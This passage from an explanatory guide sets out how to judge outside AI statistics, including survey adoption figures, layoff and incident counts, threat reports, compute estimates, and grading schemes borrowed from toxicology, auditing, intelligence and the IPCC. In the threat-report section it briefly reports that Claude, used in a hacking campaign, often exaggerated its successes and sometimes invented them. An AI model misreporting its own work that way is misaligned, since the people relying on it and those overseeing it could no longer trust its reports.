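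The success rate is also easily lost. A horizon of 17 weeks at 50% would mean the model fails half of such tasks, which few employers would accept from a person given a four-month project. The figure also applies only to the kind of tasks METR tests. In its statement on Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's card, METR says that current models are especially strong where success is clearly measurable and feedback is plentiful. It suspects that much real AI research offers sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations do. A 17-week horizon therefore doesn't show that the model can reliably run any four-month research project.

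In Epoch AI's simpler conversion, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months. This relationship may not hold for later models.

METR's time horizons are one of the 32 outside leaderboards in Epoch AI's list, so a longer horizon helps raise a model's ECI. An assessment that cites the two figures as separate confirmations of the same trend counts some of the evidence twice. Anthropic's index, which uses Epoch AI's public data, may include that evidence a third time.

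## Which public statistics about AI use, harm and computing power can be relied on?

Many figures in AI assessments don't come from tests of models, such as the share of businesses that use AI, the number of people it has harmed and the computing power used to develop a new model. Assessors can almost never reproduce these figures, because doing so could mean repeating a survey of 200,000 businesses. Good surveys are reliable for the people and the question they cover. Counts of incidents are much weaker evidence, especially of trends. Estimates of computing power are useful as long as the assessor also reports their range.

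### Surveys of businesses and workers

In late 2026 Goldman Sachs published two figures for AI use by American businesses. Its AI Adoption Tracker gives 25.0%, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), while its report on small businesses gives 86%, according to *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026). Both can be right because they cover different groups. The 25.0% comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of every size. The 86% comes from 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for entrepreneurs, who are probably keener on new tools than the average small-business owner.

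Other well-known surveys seem to disagree just as much. Gallup's page *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 53% of US employees were using AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function.

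Much of the disagreement between surveys of AI use arises because some count businesses and others count people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 26.6% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56.2% of workers. Large firms use AI more, so a figure that counts workers will be higher than one that counts firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows this difference within a single survey. Around the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

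The surveys also cover different periods. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks, while Gallup's broadest category includes anyone who uses AI a few times a year. An employee who used a chatbot to edit three emails in the spring counts toward Gallup's 53%, but her employer could truthfully answer "no" to the Census Bureau in October. Gallup's figures for more regular use are lower, at 32% for a few times a week or more and 16% for daily use.

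McKinsey's respondents are also unusual in how many work for large companies or hold senior positions. Of the 1,719 respondents, spread across 97 countries, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for having too many respondents from one country but not too many from large companies. Of the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own jobs, 654 are top executives, and Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

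Allen also discusses the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to senior leaders at US firms.

| Survey | What counts as use | Result | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported in December 2026 | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% of US businesses | How many US businesses use AI |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% of US employees | How many workers use AI, and how often |
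| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | 89% of respondents | How practice is changing at organisations like the respondents' |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | The firm has adopted AI | 78% of the labour force works at such a firm | The most workers who could have access to AI through their employer |

These figures don't contradict each other. But if an assessor writes that "89% of companies use AI" and cites McKinsey, the Census figure shows that the claim is badly wrong, at least for the United States.

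Even a survey's own publisher can misstate what a figure measures. Gallup found that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, but further down the same page it restates this as "49% of U.S. organizations". The share of organisations is a different quantity and probably much smaller.

Lichtenberg's article makes a similar mistake. It gives the Census figure of 25.0% and then says that "another 28.2%" of businesses expect to use AI within six months, which suggests that more than half will soon be users. But the Census Bureau asks every business whether it expects to be using AI, including those that already do, so the 28.2% almost certainly includes most of the 25.0%. The expected increase is therefore about three points, not 28. The article itself supports this reading, because it mentions that adoption is 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months earlier. That makes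 the earlier prediction 22.7%, which fits the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), where 20–23% of all businesses expected to be using AI.

Sampling error matters less than any of this. About 20,000 businesses answered each round of the Census survey in late 2025. With a simple random sample of that size, a figure of 25% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, and the change between two rounds has a margin of about 0.8. The latest rise in Goldman's tracker was 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from sampling error if it compares single rounds. Nonresponse is a bigger concern, because only about a tenth of the roughly 200,000 businesses contacted in each round reply.

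### When the question changes

Surveys are usually most reliable for trends, because their biases tend to stay the same from one round to the next. Daily AI use at work rose from 8% in Gallup's mid-2025 survey, which Allen cites, to 16% in August 2026. This is good evidence of growth even if both figures are slightly wrong. This advantage is lost when the question changes, and the Census Bureau has changed its question twice in a year.

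In November 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured rate of AI use jumped from about 10% to 17%, and attributes the jump to the new wording. The old question probably missed many firms that use AI outside production. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, and only 21% for production.

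Several early papers took the low American figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. The St. Louis Fed economists think this slow spread was mostly an illusion. The new wording may still miss some AI use. The economists would have expected about 34% of US firms to be using AI for some purpose in early 2025, based on the pattern within Europe. That is twice the share later measured with the revised question. One possible reason is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget.

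Short-term changes in the old series also misled people. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show AI use at large companies falling, from roughly 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new question, use at companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, so the earlier dip, whatever its cause, was not the start of a long decline.

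The second change followed a presidential order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". From October 19, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the former name. In the first results, the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%.

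Whether AI use fell depends on how one treats the businesses that didn't know. The share of all businesses using AI fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, but among those that gave a definite answer it rose from 27.2% (24.6 out of 90.4) to 28.1% (24.2 out of 86.1). Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "don't know" answers, and the businesses that respond differ from one round to the next. An assessor should mark the break in the series and avoid drawing conclusions from small changes across it.

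The definition of "use" also changes over the years in McKinsey's long-running chart. In 2017 it meant using AI in a core part of the business or at scale, in 2018–19 building at least one AI capability into products or processes, from 2020 adopting AI in at least one function, and in 2025 and 2026 regularly using it in at least one function. Tinkoff and colleagues explain this in a footnote, which people will probably leave out when they copy the chart into a slide.

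Survey answers about the future deserve less trust than answers about the present. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year. This is evidence of what managers believe, and perhaps of what they plan, but it is a poor forecast of job losses.

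### Counts of layoffs and incidents

A count of events depends on people reporting each one, and often on someone deciding what caused it. Layoffs show how much this can matter. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and blame on AI. Lichtenberg gives the firm's totals as 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. The total rose back to 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

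A few large announcements probably account for much of the 97% fall over the summer in job cuts attributed to AI, and for the recovery within a month. AI's ability to replace workers surely didn't change that much so quickly. Employers also choose which reason to give, and some may find it more flattering to blame AI than weak sales.

The count misses jobs lost through hiring freezes or when people who leave aren't replaced, and it includes announced cuts that employers may never carry out or would have made anyway. It can therefore be too low or too high, so it isn't a safe minimum for the number of jobs lost to AI. It can support a claim about what employers say, which is sometimes all an assessment needs.

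It also goes out of date quickly. Lichtenberg's December 4 article calls the layoff count flat and cites October as the year's lowest month, although Challenger had published the November rebound the day before.

Databases of AI incidents have similar weaknesses. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses, takes reports that people submit, mostly news stories, and its editors decide which reports describe the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles about AI incidents. Neither can record a harm that nobody wrote about, and the OECD's software can also misclassify articles.

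The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of real incidents multiplied by the share that gets recorded. If journalists become more interested in AI and the recorded share rises from 5% to 10%, the count doubles with no change in harm. Even if real incidents doubled, that might not mean AI had become more dangerous, because if the number of uses had also doubled, the risk per use would be the same.

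Both databases depend heavily on the news, so the counts in both will rise if press coverage grows, and comparing them doesn't solve this problem. An assessor can use them to show that a certain kind of harm has happened, and to find cases worth reading about in detail. To claim that harm is becoming more frequent, an assessor would need a source that records events whether or not they are newsworthy, such as hospital records or insurance claims, along with some measure of how much people use AI.

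### Company threat reports

The best-known company report on AI misuse is Anthropic's November 2025 account of a hacking campaign. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The *International AI Safety Report* repeated the account's claim that AI did 80–90% of the work in an intrusion.

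Some security researchers objected that Anthropic's report left out the technical traces that normally accompany such findings, like the network addresses or malicious files involved. Defenders could have searched their own systems for those traces, both to protect themselves and to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic argued for publishing because defenders need to know how attackers use AI. It also disclosed, awkwardly for a company that sells the model, that Claude had often exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them.

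The criticism seems fair, but it gives little reason to doubt that the campaign took place. It gives more reason to doubt the details only Anthropic could measure, including the 80–90% figure. That figure also depends on how one divides up the work. For example, choosing the targets may take a person ten minutes but matter more than thousands of automated requests.

Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of a threat report, for instance if a victim comes forward, another company finds the same attackers in its own logs, or prosecutors bring charges. Without such confirmation, an assessor can attribute the claim to the company, for example by writing that Anthropic reported a largely automated campaign. Threat reports can't show how common misuse is, because a company that bans twice as many accounts as last year may have more criminals among its customers or more investigators looking for them.

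### Estimates of computing power

When nobody publishes the real number, analysts estimate it with a model. Goldman's tracker, for example, estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs higher than if it had followed the wider trend in construction since 2022. A different assumption about that trend would give a different number. Lichtenberg warns that the figure isn't comparable with the 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, although the headline puts the two side by side.

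Estimates of AI computing power work in much the same way. Epoch AI produces many of those that assessments quote. The computing power used to train a model, or training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Developers of leading models seldom disclose it, so outsiders use one of two formulas:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data
- training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

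Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation. The run uses about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If outsiders know only that the developer had between 10,000 and 40,000 chips and that utilisation was probably between 30% and 50%, the total could be anywhere from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, almost a sevenfold range.

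The estimate is precise enough to distinguish a leading model from one that used a hundredth as much computing power. It isn't precise enough to show whether the model falls under a rule that applies above 10²⁶ operations, because its range includes that threshold. Quoting only the central estimate would hide this uncertainty from the person deciding whether the rule applies.

Analysts can estimate the world's stock of AI chips by dividing chip makers' revenue by the price per chip. If a company earns $100 billion from chips that cost between $25,000 and $40,000 each, it has sold between 2.5 and 4 million. Some of those will still be in warehouses or not yet connected to power, so fewer chips are in use than have been sold.

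An assessor should quote such an estimate with its date, its range and the probability that the range is meant to cover, and ideally say whether the developer disclosed any of the inputs. Growth rates tend to be more reliable than totals. If an analyst overestimates utilisation by a fifth every year, every total is too high by a fifth, but the annual growth rate is still correct.

### How one ransomware figure spread

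Checking a statistic against a second source doesn't help if that source copied the first. In September 2025, several security websites published the claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) described 80.83% of about 2,800 incidents as "powered by artificial intelligence" and called the data comprehensive. Rosenquist (2025) wrote in a syndicated blog post that criminals had adopted AI faster than the industry predicted. MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, published its own post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence."

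All three lead back to one working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), dated April 10. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products.

The paper's title made a stronger claim than its text. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a repost of a news story, quotes the paper as attributing 80.83% of events to "threat actors utilizing AI". On a natural reading, this includes every attack by a group that uses AI for anything at all, so a gang that once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note would have all its attacks counted. The title called the attacks "AI-Driven", and Sivesind's article added that criminals were deploying AI systems able to run whole campaigns by themselves.

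Even the weaker claim had little evidence behind it. Gooding (2025) found that the paper cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, although none of them mention AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI, without evidence, and included Emotet, malicious software that he said had been gone for years. According to Techzine, critics could not tell how the researchers had determined that AI was involved. Beaumont also pointed to better data. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that companies that respond to attacks still find that intruders mostly get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched equipment.

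MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave its blog post a more neutral title. The articles that had repeated the figure remained available, so someone who searches for the statistic can still find several publications that appear to agree.

Agreement among articles is weak evidence when they all rely on the same investigation. Suppose an assessor gives a claim even odds of being true, and an investigation is twice as likely to support a true claim as a false one. Three independent supporting investigations raise the odds to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Three articles about a single supporting investigation raise them only to 2 to 1, or 67%. If that investigation turns out to be worthless, the odds return to even, however many articles reported it.

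Counting sources therefore means tracing each one back to whoever collected the data. The Goldman tracker, Lichtenberg's article and the IBTimes UK story about the tracker all repeat the Census figure of 25.0%, so they count as one source for it. That is harmless here because the Census Bureau publishes its questions and data. Gallup's survey of employees is a separate source because Gallup asked different people.

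Another famous statistic from 2025, that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, also comes from a single source, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. The statistic's meaning changed as it spread. According to the report, as quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), 5% of integrated pilots are "extracting millions in value" while most have no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada (2025) wrote that the successful 5% achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". AI News reported that 95% of companies see no measurable return. A pilot that saves $200,000 a year would not count as a success by the first description, but it would be a measurable return by the third. The third also counts companies instead of pilots, and a company with one successful pilot and nineteen failed ones could still see a return.

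It is unclear whether the data support any of these versions. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) says the report comes closest to measuring failure in a chart of the drop from pilots to production for specialised tools, and asks whether the 95% is really "5% of 20%". If 20% of organisations tried such a tool and 5% put one into production, a quarter of those that tried it succeeded. Futuriom also quotes a critic, Werbach, who called on the project to release its full data or retract the report.

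There is better evidence for the broader claim that AI has so far had little measurable effect on most companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some operating profit to AI. These are separate surveys with known samples, so an assessor can cite either one for this claim instead of the 95% figure.

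## How can an outside source be judged without repeating its work?

Chemical regulators, auditors and intelligence analysts have long relied on work they can't repeat, and their professions have written schemes for judging it. AI is only starting to get its own rules on evidence, but much of the advice in these schemes applies to AI data, even though they weren't designed for it. Researchers have tested some of the schemes on the people who use them, so the weaknesses of those schemes are known.

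### Reliability grades in toxicology

A regulator deciding whether a pesticide is safe for fish depends on other people's experiments, including the manufacturer's. In *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating the Quality of Experimental Toxicological and Ecotoxicological Data* (1997), Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, who all worked for the chemical company BASF, proposed sorting such studies into four categories.

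- **Reliable without restrictions:** the study follows recognised testing guidelines, preferably under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a formal quality system for laboratories.
- **Reliable with restrictions:** the study departs from the guidelines but is well documented and scientifically acceptable.
- **Not reliable:** the method was unsuitable, or the documentation doesn't convince an expert.
- **Not assignable:** there is too little detail to judge. The original wording, which the Indian trade body Chemexcil quotes in a booklet, includes results listed only in "short abstracts or secondary literature".

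Many regulators still use these categories. They generally accept studies with either of the "reliable" grades and reject the rest, although they sometimes use a rejected study as supporting information.

The "not assignable" category is the most useful one for AI. The CyberGym score in the IMF note belongs there until the reader opens Anthropic's system card. Nearly all the results in the database behind *Evaluation Cards* also belong there, if one is strict, because they have missing settings. An assessor who gives a number this grade should look for more information or avoid basing any important conclusion on it, but the grade doesn't mean the number is wrong.

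Critics of the Klimisch method mainly object that it rewards formal compliance. Kase, Korkaric and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)*, tested this with 75 risk assessors from 12 countries. The assessors graded eight studies, first with the Klimisch method and some months later with CRED, a newer checklist with about 20 reliability criteria. No assessor graded the same study with both methods.

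Two of the eight documents described the same experiment, one as a GLP laboratory report and the other as a journal article. Assessors using the Klimisch method graded the laboratory report higher than the article, and none called the report unreliable. When assessors used CRED, 12 of 19 called the laboratory report unreliable, citing problems such as insufficient control data and possible loss of the test substance.

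In another study, the experimenters exposed algae to more insecticide than water can dissolve. Only one of the 17 assessors who used the Klimisch method noticed, and that person still graded the study "reliable with restrictions". Nearly all the assessors who rejected the study under CRED gave the excess concentration as a reason. Both methods mention solubility, but CRED lists it as a separate item, while Klimisch and colleagues put their criteria in running text.

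Kase and colleagues were testing a method from their own project, and eight studies is a small sample. Average agreement between assessors rose only from 45% to 56% on their scale, which they call a trend. Still, it is hard to dismiss the finding that one experiment received two different grades.

AI has its own versions of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), such as using a well-known testing framework, recording every setting, and having engineers review the benchmark. A score produced this way looks credible. Good documentation makes faults easier to find, but someone still has to look for them. SWE-bench Verified had all of these safeguards and was still faulty.

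### The EPA's five factors

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives many studies produced outside its control. In *A Summary of General Assessment Factors* (2003), the agency lists five things it considers before using them. The document is not legally binding and has no scores or pass marks. The EPA later issued an addendum on how to document such reviews.

The factors work for surveys as well as experiments. The table applies them to assess how well McKinsey's finding that 89% of respondents' organisations regularly use AI would serve as evidence about US businesses.

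| EPA factor | What the agency considers | McKinsey's 89% as evidence about US businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Whether the methods suit the intended application | Weak, because weighting by national GDP doesn't correct for the many respondents from large companies |
| Applicability and utility | Whether the information is relevant to the intended use | Poor, because respondents came from 97 countries and 36% worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue |
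| Clarity and completeness | Whether the producer documents data, methods and sponsors | Fairly good, because McKinsey describes the sample, the weighting and the definition of use |
| Uncertainty and variability | Whether the producer evaluates the possible error | A random sample of 1,719 would have a margin of about 1.5 points, but this sample isn't random, so the real error could be far larger |
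| Evaluation and review | Whether anyone has independently verified or reviewed the information | The Census Bureau's separate survey gives 25.0% for US businesses |

The survey is well documented, but that doesn't make the claim any stronger. This is a good reason not to combine the factors into a total score. In the toxicology test, one assessor rejected a study that met 90% of the CRED criteria, and another accepted a study that met 47%. Neither assessor was necessarily careless, because a single fatal flaw can outweigh any number of minor strengths.

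The EPA also bases the data quality it requires on how the data will be used. When data are uncertain, the agency may have to choose whether to use them anyway, rely on a default assumption or pay for new research. AI assessors face the same choice but rarely tell readers that they made it.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced BenchRisk, a more mechanical scheme for AI benchmarks. They used public documents on 26 benchmarks to collect 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures that reduce the risk. A benchmark earns points for each measure it has in place.

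For example, developers can make a benchmark less reliable by running it as often as they like. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1, so the risk is 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts on-demand testing, which McGregor and colleagues estimate cuts the likelihood by 70%. This lowers the risk to 0.24, and AILuminate gets about 0.6 points for the reduction. WinoGrande, an older reasoning test, gets no points for this problem because anyone can run it.

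All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one area. The exact scores deserve less trust, because the severities and likelihoods are expert guesses. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. Their kappa was 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

BenchRisk also awards points for keeping a benchmark's answers private. This protects against contamination, but it also helped hide FrontierMath's errors until 2026. Because BenchRisk scores only the benchmark, a good score is no evidence that a particular developer ran the test fairly.

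### Grading the source and the claim separately

During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter and a number. The letter rates the source's record, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F for a source that nobody can judge yet. The number rates the claim itself, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable, with 6 if there is no basis for judging. NATO intelligence staff use a version of the code today.

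The false ransomware statistic from 2025 shows why grading the source and the claim separately can be better than giving a single grade. MIT's business school is a respected source, and many readers would have given it an A or a B. The claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks deserved a 5, or at best a 4, because people who respond to such attacks were seeing something quite different. A grade of B5 would have warned readers to doubt the claim, whereas "according to MIT" gave no warning. A careless grader might still have given the claim a 1 because so many websites repeated the figure.

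The code also works for benchmark scores, as long as the assessor grades a specific claim. If developers' figures are almost always correct, as Chan thinks, then "Anthropic measured 83.1% on CyberGym" might get a B2. "Mythos Preview can find 83% of the unknown flaws in a program" would get a much worse number than 2, although the source and the percentage are the same.

People struggle to judge the two grades separately. Graders mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, so the number adds little to the letter. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains read the same codes in two different tasks, and about a third of their interpretations were inconsistent or ambiguous. In later experiments, intelligence analysts' judgements were less stable when one grade was high and the other low, which is the situation the code was designed for.

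AI assessments would therefore do better to use words instead of a code to distinguish a source's record from whether anyone has confirmed the specific figure. For example, "The developer's past figures have been accurate, but nobody has confirmed this one" fits on one line, and readers can understand it without a key.

The code also does not account for a source's motives. A developer with an excellent record can still choose which results to publish, and a tester can accurately report a number without having tried hard to elicit the model's abilities.

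### What US intelligence analysts must disclose

Intelligence Community Directive 206 sets the citation rules for US intelligence agencies. It dates from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and was still on the government's official list of directives in April 2026. Its full text is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*.

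Analysts must cite a source whenever a specific judgement depends on it, and should choose the most original source that has the information in usable form. They should describe anything that affects the source's credibility, such as its access to the facts, its motives, its possible bias and the age of its information. If a source may change or disappear, their agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

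Under the directive, material that only gives context goes in a separate list, after the sources that support the judgements. This is close to the distinction between deciding and background evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, has 1,451 references in one list, so a reader can't tell which twenty or so would change a conclusion if they were wrong. The directive also strongly encourages a short summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most and where they conflict.

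A newer standard covers data that pass through an intermediary. Federal News Network reported that the government issued it in December 2024 because of the growth of AI and of public and commercial data. According to Pangea Research, if a data provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created the data, where they are hosted and what the provider changed.

That rule would fix a common fault in AI assessments. An analyst who took an outside score from Epoch AI's database would have to name the leaderboard it came from as well as include the ready-made citation. An analyst who used Stanford HAI's figures for SWE-bench Verified would have to note that Stanford had divided the scores by a human baseline.

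These rules cover disclosure, so an analyst can follow all of them and still cite a source that is wrong. Agencies also remove the sourcing information from any product they release, so the public sees little of the benefit. AI assessors usually have no secret sources to protect and can publish all of it.

### Company figures and outside figures in an audit

Auditors who check a company's accounts follow International Standard on Auditing 500 when they decide what counts as evidence. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) is the British edition. The auditor's duties depend on how the information came about:

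- **Figures from the company itself.** The auditor must evaluate whether they are reliable enough, which can mean obtaining separate evidence that they are accurate and complete.
- **Work by an expert whom the company used.** If the work is significant, the auditor must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, and understand what the expert did.
- **Information for a broad range of users,** such as official statistics or market prices. The auditor must consider whether it is relevant and reliable, but often needs to do less.

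AI assessments tend to treat a system card like an official statistic because anyone can download it. But in an assessment of Anthropic's model, Anthropic's scores are the company's own figures, and an auditor would want evidence that they are accurate and complete. To an auditor, an outside tester whom the developer chose and paid resembles the company's own expert. Census data on AI use are the closest match to official statistics.

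For information from outside the company, the standard suggests looking at the provider's authority and track record, the company's ability to influence the information, any disclaimers, the methods used, and any contradictory information. If the risk is high enough, the auditor may compare the figure with one from an independent source.

Sometimes information has only one provider. If the provider is a credible authority, such as a central bank publishing the inflation rate, the auditor may only need to confirm that the number matches the bank's website. If the provider isn't credible, the auditor may have to ask how it produced the number. Anthropic was likewise the only provider of many facts about Mythos Preview. But unlike a central bank, Anthropic sells what it reports on, so matching a score to its website is a weaker check.

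An auditor who lacks a sufficient basis for judging outside information, and can't get the evidence another way, may have to report a limitation on the scope of the audit. Banco de España's warning about Mythos Preview served a similar purpose. AI assessors would have to report such limitations much more often, because auditors can usually demand to see a client's records.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) released a draft revision of the standard on August 5, 2026, with stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable (IAASB, 2026). Comments are due by December 15, 2026 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026), and the board aims to have a final text in the last quarter of 2027. Until then, auditors should follow the existing standard.

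The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised) Audit Evidence* (2022) reproduces the board's earlier draft, under which information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied some procedure to it, such as evaluating its reliability. By that definition, a score copied from a press release into an AI assessment isn't evidence yet.

### The Himalayan glacier error

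The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), much like the *International AI Safety Report*, assesses published research and does none of its own. Its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change included a false claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010.

The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article based on a scientist's remarks. The claim was not based on a published study, and anyone who followed the citations could have found this out in an afternoon.

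Simple arithmetic would also have raised doubts about the 2035 date. Ice 100 metres thick would have to thin by about 3.6 metres a year to vanish between 2007 and 2035. The larger Himalayan glaciers are thicker than 100 metres, and average thinning in the region is well under a metre a year.

The IPCC's rules at the time allowed the WWF citation, because authors could include unpublished material if reviewers had access to it and its inclusion was "fully justified". *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book on the IPCC, describes how the drafts also went through successive rounds of review by lead authors, outside experts and governments. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies that examined the IPCC's procedures in 2010, found that reviewers had commented on the glacier passage but that the authors had not adequately considered some of those comments.

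At a meeting in Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC expanded an annex to its procedures that had dealt only with unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources, so that it covered all literature (IPCC, 2011). It also added an annex on how to handle possible errors in finished reports. According to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, the IPCC holds that authors have an extra responsibility when they use literature that has not been peer reviewed. Under the new rules, newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs and social media are never acceptable.

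*The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Loose Relationship with Peer-Reviewed Science*, an opinion piece in Reason, complained that about a third of IPCC references lacked peer review and that an IPCC committee had called it "impractical" to flag them. The *International AI Safety Report* marks industry papers with asterisks, so similar flagging is possible, at least for a report of that size.

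The ban on blogs would be a mistake in AI, where AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview as web posts and OpenAI did the same with its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Peer review often takes longer than a model stays current, so an assessment limited to journal articles would mostly describe outdated models. The IPCC's idea of extra responsibility fits better, with someone assigned to read the source and answer reviewers who doubt it.

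### A procedure for AI figures

The older schemes overlap a good deal. Six steps cover most of what an AI assessor can use from them:

1. **Find the origin.** Follow the citations back to whoever produced the number, and save a copy. If the trail ends with someone who merely repeats it, don't use the number.
2. **Identify the producer's interest.** Consider who benefits if the figure is high and who benefits if it is low. A developer may want a high score in programming and a low one on a test of weapons knowledge.
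3. **Read the method.** Find out what the tasks were, how many attempts the model had and which tools it used. Then describe the result in terms of the test, not in terms of a general ability.
4. **Check the version and date.** Look for later corrections to the score, changes to the benchmark and newer versions of the model.
5. **Look for a second independent measurement.** It should come from someone who ran a test.
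6. **State the remaining doubt.** Put it next to the number, where people who copy the number will see it.

Most of the toxicologists in Kase and colleagues' test needed 20 to 60 minutes to evaluate a study. Evaluating a benchmark score that comes with a decent system card should take about as long. Databases can speed up some steps. For example, *Evaluation Cards* labels results as first-party or third-party.

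### Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym

Suppose that in December 2026 an assessor finds a consultant's slide with the claim "Claude Opus 4.6 finds 66.6% of software vulnerabilities (CyberGym)". Anthropic released the model in February 2026.

The score is Anthropic's own. Its system card for Mythos Preview rounds it to 0.67, so the consultant copied the number correctly. The assessor should cite Anthropic instead of the slide.

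**Interest.** Anthropic sells the model to programmers, so it benefits from a high score. But it also used this score as the baseline for Mythos Preview, and a low baseline makes a new model look more impressive. There is no sign that Anthropic kept the score low on purpose, but the assessor has reason to check for errors in both directions.

As with Mythos Preview, the model had one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks and had to reproduce known flaws. "Finds" should therefore be "reproduces", and "software vulnerabilities" should be "known vulnerabilities in the test".

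Checking the **version and date** changes the number, because Anthropic's April 2026 revision raised the score to 73.8%, a gain of about 110 tasks. The revision came with the launch of Claude Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.6 was by then no longer the newest Opus model.

If a search finds no outside run of CyberGym on Opus 4.6, the assessor could rerun part of the benchmark, since the model went on general sale. But it would take several hundred tasks to distinguish 73.8% from 66.6%, which is probably not worth the money for background evidence.

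With so many tasks, chance adds little doubt about the score. The test software adds much more, since one adjustment raised the score by 7.2 points and another might raise it again. The roughly 75 tasks that Epoch AI considers too vague could also make up to a fifth of the roughly 395 that the model still failed.

The assessment could then defend this sentence:

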